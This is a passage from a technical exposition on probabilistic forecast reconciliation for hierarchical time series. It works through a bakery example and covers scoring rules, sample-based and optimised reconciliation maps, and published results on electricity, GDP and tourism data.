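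The weaker condition is sufficient for a question about one series, such as whether 12 kilograms of flour will be enough, but not for a decision that involves several levels at once. For example, the marginal distributions don't determine the probability that the total stays below 12 kilograms while blueberry muffins need more than 6.

The distinction also matters when training a forecasting model. Zhang, Li and Kang (2023), in *Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation with Kullback-Leibler Divergence Regularization*, train a neural network with a penalty on the difference between the distribution of each upper series and that of the sum of its parts. The penalty makes the forecasts only approximately coherent, so the method ends by summing the bottom forecasts. The counterexample shows that a step like this would be necessary even if the penalty fell to zero.

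Panagiotelis and colleagues see no contradiction between their definition and that of Ben Taieb and colleagues, but prefer their own for two reasons. It leads naturally to a definition of reconciliation, and it extends to nonlinear constraints, where a curved surface replaces the subspace. *Nonlinear Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* (2026) makes this extension by pushing the base distribution forward through the map that sends each point to the nearest point on the surface.

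When the constraints are nonlinear and the coherent points form a curved surface, a coherent distribution can have an incoherent mean. Hu and Kang (2026), in *Coherence is not enough*, give an example with two equally likely scenarios for the number of unemployed, the labour force and the unemployment rate, $(10, 100, 0.1)$ and $(40, 200, 0.2)$. In both scenarios the rate equals the number of unemployed divided by the labour force. The means are 25, 150 and 0.15, but 25 divided by 150 is about 0.167. With linear constraints, the mean of a coherent distribution is always coherent, and the mean of the reconciled distribution is the reconciled mean.

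### The density of a reconciled distribution

If the base distribution has a density $\hat{f}$, Panagiotelis and colleagues show how to calculate the density of the reconciled one. For a projection, choose a matrix $R$ with $n - m$ independent columns such that $GR = 0$. Its columns are the directions in which the projection moves forecasts. We can write any vector as

$$
y = Sb + Ra,
$$

where $b$ gives a position on the coherent subspace and $a$ measures how far $y$ lies off it. Since $GS = I$ and $GR = 0$, multiplying by $G$ gives $Gy = b$. Reconciliation therefore keeps $b$ and discards $a$. To find the density of $b$, we change to the new coordinates and integrate over $a$:

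$$
\tilde{f}(b) = |\det(S \;\; R)| \int \hat{f}(Sb + Ra)\, da .
$$

The determinant corrects for the change in volume between the two coordinate systems. The integral adds up the base density along each line (or, in larger hierarchies, each plane or higher-dimensional space) that the projection maps to a single point. For linear maps that are not projections, Panagiotelis and colleagues replace $S$ with any matrix $G^-$ that satisfies $GG^- = I$.

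The bakery's base density is proportional to $e^{-q/2}$ with

$$
q = (y_1 - 4)^2 + (y_2 - 5)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}(y_3 - 12)^2 .
$$

OLS moves forecasts along $R = (1, 1, -1)^\top$, so we substitute $y = (b_1 + a,\ b_2 + a,\ b_1 + b_2 - a)$. Writing $u = b_1 - 5$ and $v = b_2 - 6$ for the distances from the OLS point forecasts, and $c = a + 1$, gives

$$
q = u^2 + v^2 + \tfrac{9}{4}\left(c + \tfrac{u+v}{3}\right)^2 .
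$$

Integrating over $c$ turns the last term into a constant and leaves a density proportional to $e^{-(u^2 + v^2)/2}$. The reconciled bottom series are therefore independent and normal, with means 5 and 6 and variance 1 each.

For MinT the direction is $(1, 1, -4)^\top$. With $u = b_1 - 4.5$, $v = b_2 - 5.5$ and $c = a + \tfrac{1}{2}$, the same steps give

$$
q = u^2 + v^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}(u + v)^2 + 6c^2 .
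$$

The term $\tfrac{1}{4}(u+v)^2$ remains after integration and makes bottom values less likely when their sum is far from 10. The bottom series now have variances of $5/6$ and a covariance of $-1/6$.

A coherent distribution has no ordinary density in three dimensions, because all its probability lies on a plane, which has no volume. It can have a density per unit area on that plane. A unit square of bottom values maps to a region of area $\sqrt{3}$ on the plane, so the density at $Sb$ is $\tilde{f}(b)/\sqrt{3}$.

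### One base forecast, two coherent distributions

With normal base forecasts we can skip the integral, because a linear map of a normal distribution is again normal. If the base distribution has mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $V$, then

$$
\hat{y} \sim N(\mu, V) \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \tilde{y} \sim N(SG\mu,\ SGVG^\top S^\top).
$$

The same formulas hold for the location and scale of any elliptical distribution, a family that also includes the heavier-tailed multivariate $t$. For the bakery, with $V = \mathrm{diag}(1, 1, 4)$, the covariance matrices of $(Y_1, Y_2, Y_3)$ are

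$$
\text{OLS: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
\text{MinT: } \begin{pmatrix} 5/6 & -1/6 & 2/3 \\ -1/6 & 5/6 & 2/3 \\ 2/3 & 2/3 & 4/3 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

In both matrices the third row is the sum of the first two, as the constraint requires.

| Distribution | Mean | Variance of $Y_1$ and of $Y_2$ | Covariance of $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ | Variance of $Y_3$ | Probability that $Y_3 > 12$ |
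|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (4, 5, 12) | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Bottom-up | (4, 5, 9) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.02 |
| OLS | (5, 6, 11) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.24 |
| MinT | (4.5, 5.5, 10) | 5/6 | −1/6 | 4/3 | 0.04 |

Bottom-up, OLS and MinT turn the same base forecast into three different coherent distributions. The baker's chance of running out is about one in four under OLS and one in twenty-four under MinT. The bottom-up and OLS distributions have the same covariance matrix here, so they differ only in their means.

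MinT makes the reconciled forecasts of the two muffin series negatively correlated, although the base forecasts are independent. The forecast of the total provides information about the sum of the two series but not about how it divides between them. Because that forecast narrows the range of likely sums, a larger amount for blueberry muffins makes a smaller amount for chocolate chip muffins more likely.

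The variances equal the expected squared errors in the previous section because both come from the same matrix. So if the base forecasts are unbiased and $V$ is the true covariance of their errors, the variances of each reconciled distribution correctly measure the average size of its errors. MinT's errors are smaller, so its distribution is narrower. If $V$ is wrong, a narrow distribution may be overconfident.

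According to Hu and Kang, the constraint fixes the support of the distribution, where the probability can lie, but not how the probability is spread over it. Coherence alone therefore doesn't determine which distribution to use. We can choose $G$ using, for example, a proper scoring rule.

### Reconciling a sample

Many forecasting models produce only simulated outcomes, not a formula for a density. Panagiotelis and colleagues prove that applying $\psi$ to each draw in a sample from the base distribution gives a sample from the reconciled distribution. This holds because a reconciled draw $\psi(\hat{y})$ falls in $A$ exactly when the original draw $\hat{y}$ falls in $\psi^{-1}(A)$.

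Here are three draws for the bakery.

| Base draw | Discrepancy | After OLS | After MinT |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4.6, 4.2, 13.0) | 4.2 | (6.0, 5.6, 11.6) | (5.3, 4.9, 10.2) |
| (3.1, 5.9, 9.6) | 0.6 | (3.3, 6.1, 9.4) | (3.2, 6.0, 9.2) |
| (5.0, 5.5, 9.0) | −1.5 | (4.5, 5.0, 9.5) | (4.75, 5.25, 10.0) |

With thousands of such draws, the baker can estimate the probability of running out as the fraction of reconciled totals above 12. The base distribution can be skewed or have several peaks, and the forecaster can change the simulation model without changing the reconciliation step.

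The draws must, however, come from a *joint* base distribution, and separate forecasts give only the marginals. Dependence between the series can change the result substantially. In the earlier example, suppose the error in the total is the sum of the two muffin errors plus independent noise of variance 2. The marginal variances are still 1, 1 and 4, but the variance of the total after OLS is 2.89, compared with 2 when the errors are independent. Treating the base forecasts as independent would therefore understate the uncertainty of the reconciled total.

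### Ranked samples and reordered samples

Forecasters reconciled samples before anyone had defined a reconciled distribution. In *Reconciliation of probabilistic forecasts with an application to wind power*, Jeon, Panagiotelis and Petropoulos (2018) forecast the output of two wind farms in Crete over periods ranging from an hour to a day. They simulated each level of this temporal hierarchy separately, combined the simulations into vectors, and multiplied each vector by a projection matrix. This projection is the push-forward, though they did not justify it formally.

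They tried three ways of combining the simulations:

- *Stacking* joins the simulated paths as they are. It keeps the dependence within each level, such as between successive hours, but treats the levels as independent.
- *Ranking* sorts the simulated values of each series and puts the smallest values together, then the second smallest, and so on.
- *Permuting* shuffles the values of each series, which removes the dependence within levels as well.

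Ranking makes all the series rise and fall together perfectly, which is called *comonotonic* dependence. In the bakery, every ranked base draw has the form $(4 + z,\ 5 + z,\ 12 + 2z)$, where $z$ is a standard normal variable. OLS turns this into $(5 + z,\ 6 + z,\ 11 + 2z)$, so the total has variance 4 instead of 2, and the probability of running out is 0.31 instead of 0.24. Ranking is reasonable if blueberry and chocolate chip muffins sell well in the same weeks, but not if customers switch between the two.

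Ranking is equivalent to reconciling quantiles, since each ranked vector contains the same quantile of every series, so the resulting quantiles add up. This is attractive in a published table, but the quantiles of most coherent distributions don't add up. With independent base forecasts, OLS gives 95% quantiles of 6.6 and 7.6 kilograms for the two kinds of muffin. These sum to about 14.3, while the 95% quantile of the total is 13.3, because the two kinds seldom both need an unusually large amount in the same week.

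Hu and Kang prove, under mild conditions, that the true quantiles add up at every probability level only if the bottom series are comonotonic. To measure the size of the problem, they calculated the national 95% quantile in two ways for 28 quarterly forecasts, using Australian tourism data with 76 regions. One method reconciled the distribution and then read off the quantile, and the other read off the quantiles and then reconciled them. Under bottom-up reconciliation, the two results differed by a median of 1.6 times the width of the reconciled 90% prediction interval.

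Ben Taieb, Taylor and Hyndman took a different approach, first proposed in *Coherent Probabilistic Forecasts for Hierarchical Time Series* (2017). Their 2020 study uses electricity readings from 1,578 British homes, which with 55 upper series form a hierarchy of 1,633. Estimating the dependence between all the homes at once would be very difficult, so they work upwards through the hierarchy:

1. Forecast the distribution of every series separately.
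2. Reconcile the means with MinT, and shift each bottom distribution to its new mean without changing its shape.
3. Draw a sample from each bottom distribution.
4. For each upper series, reorder the samples of the series directly below it so that high and low values coincide as often as they did in the past.
5. Add the reordered samples to get a sample of the upper series, and repeat at the next level up.

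The reordering in step 4 uses an *empirical copula*, which describes how the ranks of several series moved together in past data, separately from their marginal distributions. Each upper draw is a sum of lower draws, so we can trace it back to a set of values that add up at every level. The method therefore produces jointly coherent samples, even though its accompanying definition of coherence is weaker.

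In the bakery example, the forecast of the total shifts the centre of the distribution but, unlike in a push-forward with MinT, does not reduce its spread. Step 2 moves the means to $(4.5, 5.5, 10)$ and leaves the muffin variances at 1. If the past ranks show no dependence, the total has variance 2, compared with $4/3$ when MinT is applied to the whole distribution.

### What the definitions added

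Panagiotelis and colleagues criticise both earlier algorithms for mixing reconciliation with a particular way of ordering the draws. Under their own definitions, the forecaster first chooses a joint base distribution and then a map, and can study the effect of each separately. The definitions also make it possible to derive a density, which was not possible with either algorithm.

Some of their criticisms of Ben Taieb and colleagues go too far. They object that the method needs a sample of the same size as the training data, but the 2020 article describes how to get a sample of any size by resampling the past orderings. They also write that forecasts of the upper series affect only the means, but in a hierarchy with several levels, the models for the middle levels also supply the ranks for the reordering.

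Panagiotelis and colleagues compared eight methods on a simulated hierarchy of seven series, using the *energy score*, a proper scoring rule for joint forecasts of several series. With normal errors and independent normal base forecasts, both earlier algorithms did much worse than no reconciliation. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 7.8 for the ranking method and 7.2 for the method of Ben Taieb and colleagues, compared with 3.8 for unreconciled forecasts, 3.2 for OLS and 2.9 for MinT.

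The simulation was close to a worst case for ranking. To make the bottom series noisy, Panagiotelis and colleagues added a random term with variance 28 to one series in each pair and subtracted it from the other. The other shocks to these series had variances between 2 and 5.5, so the paired series tended to move in opposite directions, whereas ranking assumes that they move together. The results also depended on the score. Under the *variogram score*, which compares the differences between pairs of series, the method of Ben Taieb and colleagues was the best of the eight in this setting, though not in the others.

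Real data provide stronger evidence against the two earlier methods. For daily Australian electricity generation, a hierarchy of 23 series by energy source, both methods had significantly worse energy scores than the unreconciled forecasts. This held for all four base distributions, which either assumed normal errors or resampled past ones, and treated the series as either independent or dependent.

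### Software

The sample rule is easy to program, and several packages implement it. *Forecast Reconciliation in R* (Girolimetto, Rombouts and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of the R package FoReco. Its function `cssmp()` applies a chosen reconciliation method, least squares by default, to each draw in a sample of base forecasts. The function `csmvn()` applies the normal formula, and similar functions cover temporal and cross-temporal hierarchies. Other packages with probabilistic reconciliation include fable and ProbReco for R and reconcile for Python.

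FoReco can also prevent negative forecasts. The map $\psi$ is then no longer linear, but the sample rule still applies because its proof doesn't use linearity. Some draws are exactly zero, so the reconciled distribution can give a positive probability to using no flour for one kind of muffin.

When applying the normal formula, `csmvn()` by default uses the same type of covariance matrix for the base distribution as for the reconciliation weights. The default weights are OLS, which correspond to the identity matrix. For the bakery, these defaults would replace the variances 1, 1 and 4 with 1, 1 and 1. The variance of the reconciled total would then be $2/3$ instead of 2, and the probability of running out would appear to be 0.11 instead of 0.24. The user can avoid this by setting the base covariance separately with the argument `comb_base`.

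## Choosing the reconciliation map by a scoring rule

OLS and MinT gave the baker very different probabilities of running out of flour. Both forecasts are coherent, so we need another criterion to choose between them. We can use a proper scoring rule to compare them on past outcomes. Before looking for the map with the best score, it helps to know whether any map can produce the true distribution.

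### Recovering the true distribution

For elliptical distributions, such as the normal and the multivariate $t$, Panagiotelis and colleagues prove that one always can. They allow maps of the form

$$
\psi(\hat{y}) = S(d + G\hat{y}),
$$

where $d$ is a vector of $m$ constants that shifts the bottom forecasts. Let the base distribution have location $\hat{\mu}$ and an invertible scale matrix $\hat{\Sigma}$. The truth is coherent, so its location is $S\beta$ and its scale matrix is $\Sigma = S\Omega S^\top$, where $\beta$ and $\Omega$ describe the bottom series. The map recovers the truth if

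$$
G\hat{\Sigma}G^\top = \Omega \qquad \text{and} \qquad d = \beta - G\hat{\mu}.
$$

We can solve the first equation by factoring both matrices as $\hat{\Sigma} = AA^\top$ and $\Omega = LL^\top$, and setting $G = (L \;\; 0)A^{-1}$. Multiplying by $A^{-1}$ turns the base forecast into $n$ uncorrelated components with unit scale. The matrix $(L \;\; 0)$ keeps the first $m$ of these and combines them to give the right variances and correlations. The shift $d$ then corrects the centre.

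Take the bakery's base forecast, with means $(4, 5, 12)$ and independent errors with variances $(1, 1, 4)$. Suppose the true means for the two kinds of muffin are 5 and 6, the variances are both 1, and the correlation is 0.6. The recipe gives

$$
b_1 = \hat{y}_1 + 1, \qquad b_2 = 0.6\,\hat{y}_1 + 0.8\,\hat{y}_2 - 0.4 .
$$

The variance of $b_2$ is $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$ and its covariance with $b_1$ is 0.6, as required. This solution for $G$ does not use the forecast of the total, but others do and give exactly the same distribution. So the map can recover the true distribution even from a poor base forecast, as long as the forecast supplies random variation of the right type.

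This map is not a projection, since it turns the coherent forecast $(5, 5, 10)$ into $(6, 6.6, 12.6)$. No projection could give $b_1$ and $b_2$ variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.6. With the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ from the general form of a projection, the variance of $b_1$ is $1 - 2w_1 + 6w_1^2$, which equals 1 only if $w_1$ is 0 or $1/3$. Likewise, the variance of $b_2$ equals 1 only if $w_2$ is 0 or $1/3$. The covariance, $6w_1w_2 - w_1 - w_2$, is then either 0 or $-1/3$.

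The theorem's demanding premises limit its use to a forecaster, since the base distribution must belong to the right family. An affine map of a normal distribution is always normal, so if occasional large orders give muffin demand a long upper tail, no choice of $d$ and $G$ will reproduce that tail from a normal base forecast. Even if the true distribution is elliptical with heavy tails, the base forecast must be of the same type. Independent $t$ distributions for the three series do not have an elliptical joint distribution.

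The formulas for $d$ and $G$ also contain $\beta$ and $\Omega$, and a forecaster who knew those would not need a forecast. Panagiotelis and colleagues acknowledge this and use the theorem to justify searching among all affine maps rather than only projections.

The truth also changes from week to week, while a forecaster who estimates weights from past data keeps them fixed. Suppose that next week the base forecasts are 8 kilograms for blueberry muffins and 5 for chocolate chip, and that each is again 1 kilogram too low. The true means are then 9 and 6. The map above, which was exactly right the week before, gives 9 and 8.4. Its chocolate chip forecast is 2.4 kilograms too high because it passes part of the rise in blueberry muffins on to chocolate chip.

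If the base forecasts are unbiased every week, only a projection with $d = 0$ keeps them unbiased. The extra freedom of an affine map is therefore useful when the base forecasts are biased, or when a forecaster will accept some bias to get a better spread.

### When a projection is enough

Panagiotelis and colleagues also give a condition under which a projection recovers an elliptical truth from an unbiased base forecast:

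$$
\operatorname{rank}(\hat{\Sigma} - \Sigma) \le n - m .
$$

Let $D = \hat{\Sigma} - \Sigma$ be the error in the base scale matrix. A projection leaves the coherent part $\Sigma$ unchanged, so the scale matrix of the reconciled bottom series is $\Omega + GDG^\top$. To recover $\Omega$, the projection has to remove $D$. It collapses $n - m$ dimensions (one for the bakery), so it can only remove an error that extends over at most that many dimensions.

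For example, let the base forecast of the total equal the true sum of the two muffin series plus independent noise of variance 2. Then $D$ has rank 1, and its only nonzero entry is in the corner for the total. Bottom-up forecasting moves every forecast along $(0, 0, 1)$ and removes the noise exactly.

The condition needs the proviso that the error does not lie inside the coherent subspace. If an extra source of error raises the forecasts of $Y_1$ and $Y_3$ by the same amount, its direction is $(1, 0, 1)$. This vector is coherent, so every projection onto the coherent subspace leaves it unchanged, even though $D$ has rank 1. In the proof, the proviso is the requirement that a certain matrix be invertible.

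The condition is not necessary either, although the proof ends by stating that it is. Suppose the true muffin errors are independent with variance 1, and the base variances are $(1, 1, 4)$ with no correlations. The difference $D$ then has rank 2, one more than the condition allows, but bottom-up and OLS both recover the true variances of 1 and covariance of 0 for the two muffin series. The proof requires a $G$ with $GD = 0$, but recovery requires only $GDG^\top = 0$, which can hold without $GD = 0$ when $D$ has both positive and negative eigenvalues.

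### Why the log score fails for incoherent forecasts

The *log score* is minus the logarithm of the density that a forecast assigned to the outcome. It is the most common score for forecasts with a known density and is ordinarily proper. But Panagiotelis and colleagues prove that it is improper for comparing coherent with incoherent continuous forecasts, because an incoherent forecast can get a better expected score than the true distribution.

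To see this, describe each point by its position $p$ on the coherent plane and its distance $u$ from the plane. Let the true distribution have density $f(p)$ on the plane. Now construct an incoherent forecast that has the right density along the plane but spreads the probability slightly to either side of it:

$$
\hat{f}(p, u) = f(p)\, h(u).
$$

Every outcome is coherent and so has $u = 0$. The log score of the incoherent forecast is

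$$
-\log f(p) - \log h(0),
$$

which is lower than the score of the truth whenever $h(0) > 1$. If $h$ is a normal density, this happens when its standard deviation is below about 0.4. With a standard deviation of 0.1 kilograms, the baker's incoherent forecast beats the truth by 1.38 for every possible outcome. With 0.01 kilograms it does so by 3.69, and there is no limit to the advantage.

The comparison fails because the coherent forecast has a density per unit area and the incoherent one has a density per unit volume, so the difference in their scores depends on the units. If the baker measures flour in grams, the standard deviation of 0.1 kilograms becomes 100 grams, and the same incoherent forecast now scores 5.52 worse than the true distribution.

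Two coherent forecasts both have densities on the same plane, so the log score can compare them. It doesn't even matter whether we use all the series or only the bottom ones. In the bakery, the two densities differ by the factor $\sqrt{3}$ found earlier, which adds 0.55 to the score of every coherent forecast and leaves their order unchanged. (The argument concerns densities, so the log score needs separate treatment for counts.)

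MinT, OLS and bottom-up all produce coherent distributions, so we can rank them this way. Wickramasuriya proved in *Probabilistic forecast reconciliation under the Gaussian framework* that MinT minimises the log score if the base forecasts are jointly normal. The reason is closely related to MinT's optimality for point forecasts. If the base forecasts are unbiased and $V$ is the covariance matrix of their errors, the expected log score of a projection is

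$$
\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(GVG^\top) + \text{constant}.
$$

Among projections, MinT gives every linear combination of the bottom series the smallest variance, so it also gives their covariance matrix the smallest determinant. In the bakery example, the determinant is 1 for bottom-up and OLS and $2/3$ for MinT, so MinT's expected score is 0.20 lower.

The result depends on an assumption about the covariance matrix, which forecasters have to estimate in practice. *Modeling the uncertainty on the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2025) treats the matrix as uncertain in a Bayesian model. This model gave better prediction intervals than the usual normal formula on three tourism datasets.

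### The energy score

To compare incoherent and coherent forecasts we need a score that doesn't use densities. The *energy score* uses distances:

$$
\mathrm{ES}(P, y) = E\|X - y\|^\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}E\|X - X^*\|^\alpha ,
$$

where $y$ is the outcome, $X$ and $X^*$ are independent draws from the forecast $P$, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 2. The first term is the average distance from the draws to the outcome. On its own it would reward forecasters for putting all the probability at one central point, much as the absolute difference rewarded exaggeration in the example of the empty week. The second term prevents this by giving credit for spread. For $\alpha$ strictly below 2 the score is strictly proper. At $\alpha = 2$ it reduces to the squared distance between the outcome and the mean, so it ignores the rest of the distribution. With $\alpha = 1$ and a single series it becomes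 the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), a standard penalty for forecasts of one variable.

The score can be approximated from a sample. For example, we can use the three reconciled draws for the bakery from the previous section, with the outcome $(5, 5, 10)$ and $\alpha = 1$. After OLS, the draws are on average 1.60 from the outcome and 2.60 from each other, so the score is $1.60 - 2.60/2 = 0.30$. After MinT, the average distances are 0.98 and 1.72, and the score is 0.12. Three draws are far too few for a reliable comparison, but the calculation is the same with thousands.

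OLS never increases the squared error of a point forecast, but it can increase the energy score. It moves every draw closer to the outcome, which lowers the first term, but it also moves the draws closer to each other, which lowers the spread term subtracted from it. Suppose every base draw misses the outcome by 1 kilogram along the plane, in the same direction, and lies half a kilogram off the plane, on either side with equal probability. The energy score is $\sqrt{1.25} - 0.25 = 0.87$ before reconciliation. OLS removes the only spread in this already overconfident forecast, and the score rises to 1.

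Panagiotelis and colleagues recommend computing the energy score on the full hierarchy, even when all the forecasts are coherent. Unlike the log score, the energy score can rank forecasts differently when computed on only the bottom series. If the outcome is again $(5, 5, 10)$ and two forecasts each put all their probability on one point, then each forecast's energy score with $\alpha = 1$ is the distance from its point to the outcome.

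| Forecast | Bottom series only | Full hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 6, 12) | 1.41 | 2.45 |
| (6.5, 4.5, 11) | 1.58 | 1.87 |

The first forecast is better for the two kinds of muffin, but its errors add up in the total, while the second forecast's errors partly cancel. Both versions of the score are proper, so the true distribution has the lowest expected score under either. They differ in how they rank imperfect forecasts, and the full version counts errors in the total directly.

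The energy score may give too much weight to the upper series of a hierarchy. *Nonlinear Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* points out that the series with the largest scales generally dominate the score, and these are usually the upper ones. For its real datasets, the paper therefore computes the CRPS of each series relative to a benchmark and averages the ratios, so that a small region counts as much as the whole country.

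### Optimising the weights

To get a low energy score, we can look for the weights that would have produced the lowest score in the past. Panagiotelis and colleagues do this for one-step-ahead forecasts as follows.

1. Go back over a period of past dates. For each date, fit the base models to the data available just before it and forecast the distribution of every series.
2. Start with the OLS weights and $d = 0$.
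3. Draw two independent samples from each past base distribution.
4. Reconcile every draw with the current weights, estimate the energy score for each date from the draws and the actual outcome, and add up the scores.
5. Calculate how the total would change with a small change in each entry of $d$ and $G$, and move all the entries a little in the direction that lowers it.
6. Repeat from step 3 with fresh draws until the weights settle, and then apply them to the next base forecast.

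The energy score rarely has a formula, so each pass estimates the total and its slope. *Stochastic gradient descent*, the usual way of training neural networks, follows these noisy slopes downhill. Panagiotelis and colleagues compute the slopes by automatic differentiation and use a version of the method called Adam, which averages recent slopes and adapts the step size for each weight. The algorithm printed in their 2020 working paper adds the step, but lowering the score requires subtracting it. Their R package ProbReco carries out the whole procedure.

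The method works with any score that can be estimated from a sample, and Panagiotelis and colleagues also try the variogram score. They set the log score aside as improper, but every candidate map produces a coherent distribution, so the log score would be a legitimate objective here if the densities were available. The energy score needs only draws, which is a stronger reason to use it.

The search covers every affine map, so it has $m + mn$ parameters. That is 8 for the bakery, compared with 2 for a projection, and the number grows quickly with the size of the hierarchy.

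*Pooling Probabilistic Forecasts for Cooperative Wind Power Offering* (2025) also fits its reconciliation model by minimising the average energy score. It uses one model for all lead times, which avoids estimating separate parameters for each.

### Results on simulated data

Panagiotelis and colleagues tested the method on the previous section's simulated hierarchy of four bottom series, two subtotals and a total. The bottom series follow ARIMA processes with normal errors. For the base forecasts, software selected an ARIMA model for each series using 500 observations, so some of the models were probably wrong. To turn point forecasts into distributions, they either assumed normal errors or resampled past errors (the *bootstrap*), and they treated the series as either independent or jointly distributed. They fitted the weights using 250 past forecasts and estimated each score from 250 draws.

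The table gives the average rank of each method by energy score, where 1 is best. It omits the two earlier sampling algorithms, which ranked last in all four cases.

| Method | Independent normal | Independent bootstrap | Joint normal | Joint bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinT | 2.87 | 2.90 | 3.06 | 3.00 |
| Energy-score optimisation | 2.99 | 2.94 | 3.27 | 3.29 |
| OLS | 3.22 | 3.23 | 2.92 | 2.93 |
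| Variogram-score optimisation | 3.58 | 3.59 | 3.51 | 3.51 |
| Base | 3.75 | 3.78 | 4.03 | 4.01 |
| Bottom-up | 4.58 | 4.56 | 4.21 | 4.26 |

MinT, OLS and energy-score optimisation were all significantly better than the base forecasts and bottom-up in every column. The differences among the three were small, and their order depended on the measure. When the base forecasts were independent, optimisation had the lowest average score, but MinT had a better average rank. With joint base forecasts, MinT had the lowest average score and OLS had the best average rank. So fitting 32 parameters by optimisation brought little improvement over OLS, which requires no fitting.

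The pattern was similar in a second simulation, with skewed errors whose large values tend to coincide. The recovery theorem doesn't apply to such errors, but energy-score optimisation still had the lowest average score when the base forecasts were independent, and MinT had the lowest when they were dependent. Neither method's score differed significantly from that of OLS.

The choice of score to optimise matters somewhat. In their first simulation, with independent normal base forecasts, Panagiotelis and colleagues compared methods by the variogram score, among other measures. On that score, optimising the variogram score itself gave an average rank of 3.85, while optimising the energy score gave 4.37. MinT, which optimises neither, also had an average rank of 3.85.

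### Australian electricity generation

The results on real data are more decisive, some for the method and some against it. Panagiotelis and colleagues made one-day-ahead forecasts for the electricity hierarchy from the previous section, which has 23 series, 15 of them at the bottom level. Some of the constraints are differences. For example, the net output of batteries is what they discharge minus what they use for charging.

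The data run from June 2019 to June 2020. A small neural network was trained on 140 days and forecast each series from up to 28 days of its own past. The score optimisation used 56 days of past forecasts, and the evaluation covered 170 days. The forecast errors were clearly not normal and were correlated across series, so independent normal distributions described them badly. Resampling the errors of all series together kept both the shape of the error distributions and the correlations. These are the average ranks by energy score for the two cases.

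| Method | Independent normal | Joint bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Energy-score optimisation | 1.19 | 3.38 |
| MinT | 1.94 | 3.36 |
| OLS | 3.08 | 2.36 |
| Bottom-up | 4.25 | 2.95 |
| Base | 4.54 | 3.42 |
| Ben Taieb and colleagues | 6.34 | 6.39 |
| Jeon and colleagues (ranking) | 6.66 | 6.15 |

With independent normal base forecasts, optimisation was the best method on most days, and its lead over MinT was statistically significant. MinT chooses weights to reduce errors in the means. If the draws omit the correlations between series, the reconciled distribution can have a good centre but the wrong spread. Optimisation chooses weights based on the whole distribution, so it can also correct the spread, just as the affine map in the bakery example created a correlation of 0.6 from independent forecasts.

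When the errors were resampled jointly, the base forecasts needed much less correction, and optimisation did no better than leaving them unreconciled. OLS did best. Panagiotelis and colleagues call its lead significant, which is correct for its lead over MinT, optimisation and the base forecasts. But it leads bottom-up by only 0.59 ranks, and the standard formula for their test requires a difference of about 0.69 with seven methods and 170 days.

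The method probably did poorly because it had too many parameters for the data. For this hierarchy $d$ has 15 entries and $G$ has $15 \times 23 = 345$, so the method fitted 360 parameters on 56 days. Each day provides only 15 free numbers, because the upper series are sums of the others. The 56 days therefore provide 840 numbers, or about 2.3 per parameter, compared with about 31 in the simulation. If the base forecasts are bad enough, even poorly estimated weights can improve them a lot, but otherwise the estimation error cancels the gain. Panagiotelis and colleagues suggest that projections do well because they constrain the weights. They propose penalising large weights, or stopping the descent early, to get a similar effect.

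The ranks compare methods within a column, so they don't show whether optimised weights can make up for independent base forecasts. A forecaster who can resample errors jointly can easily correct for missing correlations before reconciliation.

These ranks come from the 2020 working paper. In the abstract of the published article (2023), Panagiotelis and colleagues again conclude that optimisation improves on the base forecasts particularly when the base models are severely wrong, and that the familiar point-forecast projections perform about as well as optimisation when the errors are milder.

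### Adding up across series and over time

Fitting all the weights is even less practical for larger hierarchies. In *Cross-temporal probabilistic forecast reconciliation*, Girolimetto, Athanasopoulos, Di Fonzo and Hyndman instead compare projections with different covariance matrices. Their forecasts must add up across series and over time. For example, the quarterly forecasts for every component of gross domestic product (GDP) must agree with the annual ones.

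The GDP data contain 95 series, each with four quarters, two half-years and one full year to forecast. That gives 665 forecasts for each year, whose covariance matrix has 221,445 distinct entries. The second dataset covers Australian tourism, with 525 monthly series and totals over 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 months. Its covariance matrix has 108 million distinct entries, which must be estimated from less than two decades of data.

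The researchers get more out of the limited data in several ways. They use multi-step forecast errors, because the usual one-step errors wrongly imply that some periods are uncorrelated. For GDP, they also let the year start in any quarter, which gives them more annual errors. For some of their matrices, they estimate only part of the covariances and derive the rest from the summing constraints.

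The evaluation covers 91 rounds of forecasts for GDP and 85 for tourism. The table gives results for normal base forecasts, averaged over all time periods. Each number is a score divided by the score of bootstrapped base forecasts, so lower is better and 1 means no difference.

| Data | Covariance matrix used for reconciliation | CRPS | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | none (base forecasts) | 0.976 | 0.970 |
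| GDP | variances only (WLS) | 0.895 | 0.864 |
| GDP | block-diagonal, with shrinkage | 0.930 | 0.895 |
| GDP | derived from the quarterly series | 1.001 | 0.992 |
| Tourism | none (base forecasts) | 0.973 | 0.951 |
| Tourism | variances only (WLS) | 0.957 | 0.927 |
| Tourism | block-diagonal, with shrinkage | 0.951 | 0.891 |
| Tourism | derived from the bottom series | 1.019 | 0.860 |

For GDP, WLS lowered the CRPS by 8% and the energy score by 11% compared with the normal base forecasts. Its average rank by CRPS was 1.96 among six methods, against 4.13 for no reconciliation. Most of the gain came in the annual forecasts, where the energy score fell by 19%, compared with 4% for the quarterly ones. The more elaborate matrix derived from the quarterly series made the forecasts worse than no reconciliation, so its extra parameters did more harm than good, as they did with score optimisation.

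For the tourism data, the best method depends on the score. Deriving the matrix from the bottom series gave the best energy score in the table but the worst CRPS. In the annual forecasts, its energy score was 22% lower than that of the base forecasts, while its CRPS was 5% higher. The CRPS figure averages ratios with equal weight on every series, whereas large series dominate the energy score. The method probably improved the forecasts of the big totals and worsened those of many small regions, so a national tourism agency and a regional hotel owner could reasonably prefer different maps.

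The results also depended on the starting distribution. Girolimetto and colleagues report that the best cross-temporal methods significantly outperform the base forecasts on both the CRPS and the energy score. But when they bootstrapped the tourism base forecasts, five of the six reconciliation methods in their main comparison raised the energy score. WLS lowered the CRPS by about 1% but raised the energy score by 13%. Only the matrix derived from the bottom series lowered the energy score, by 7%.

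## Conditioning on the constraints instead of projecting

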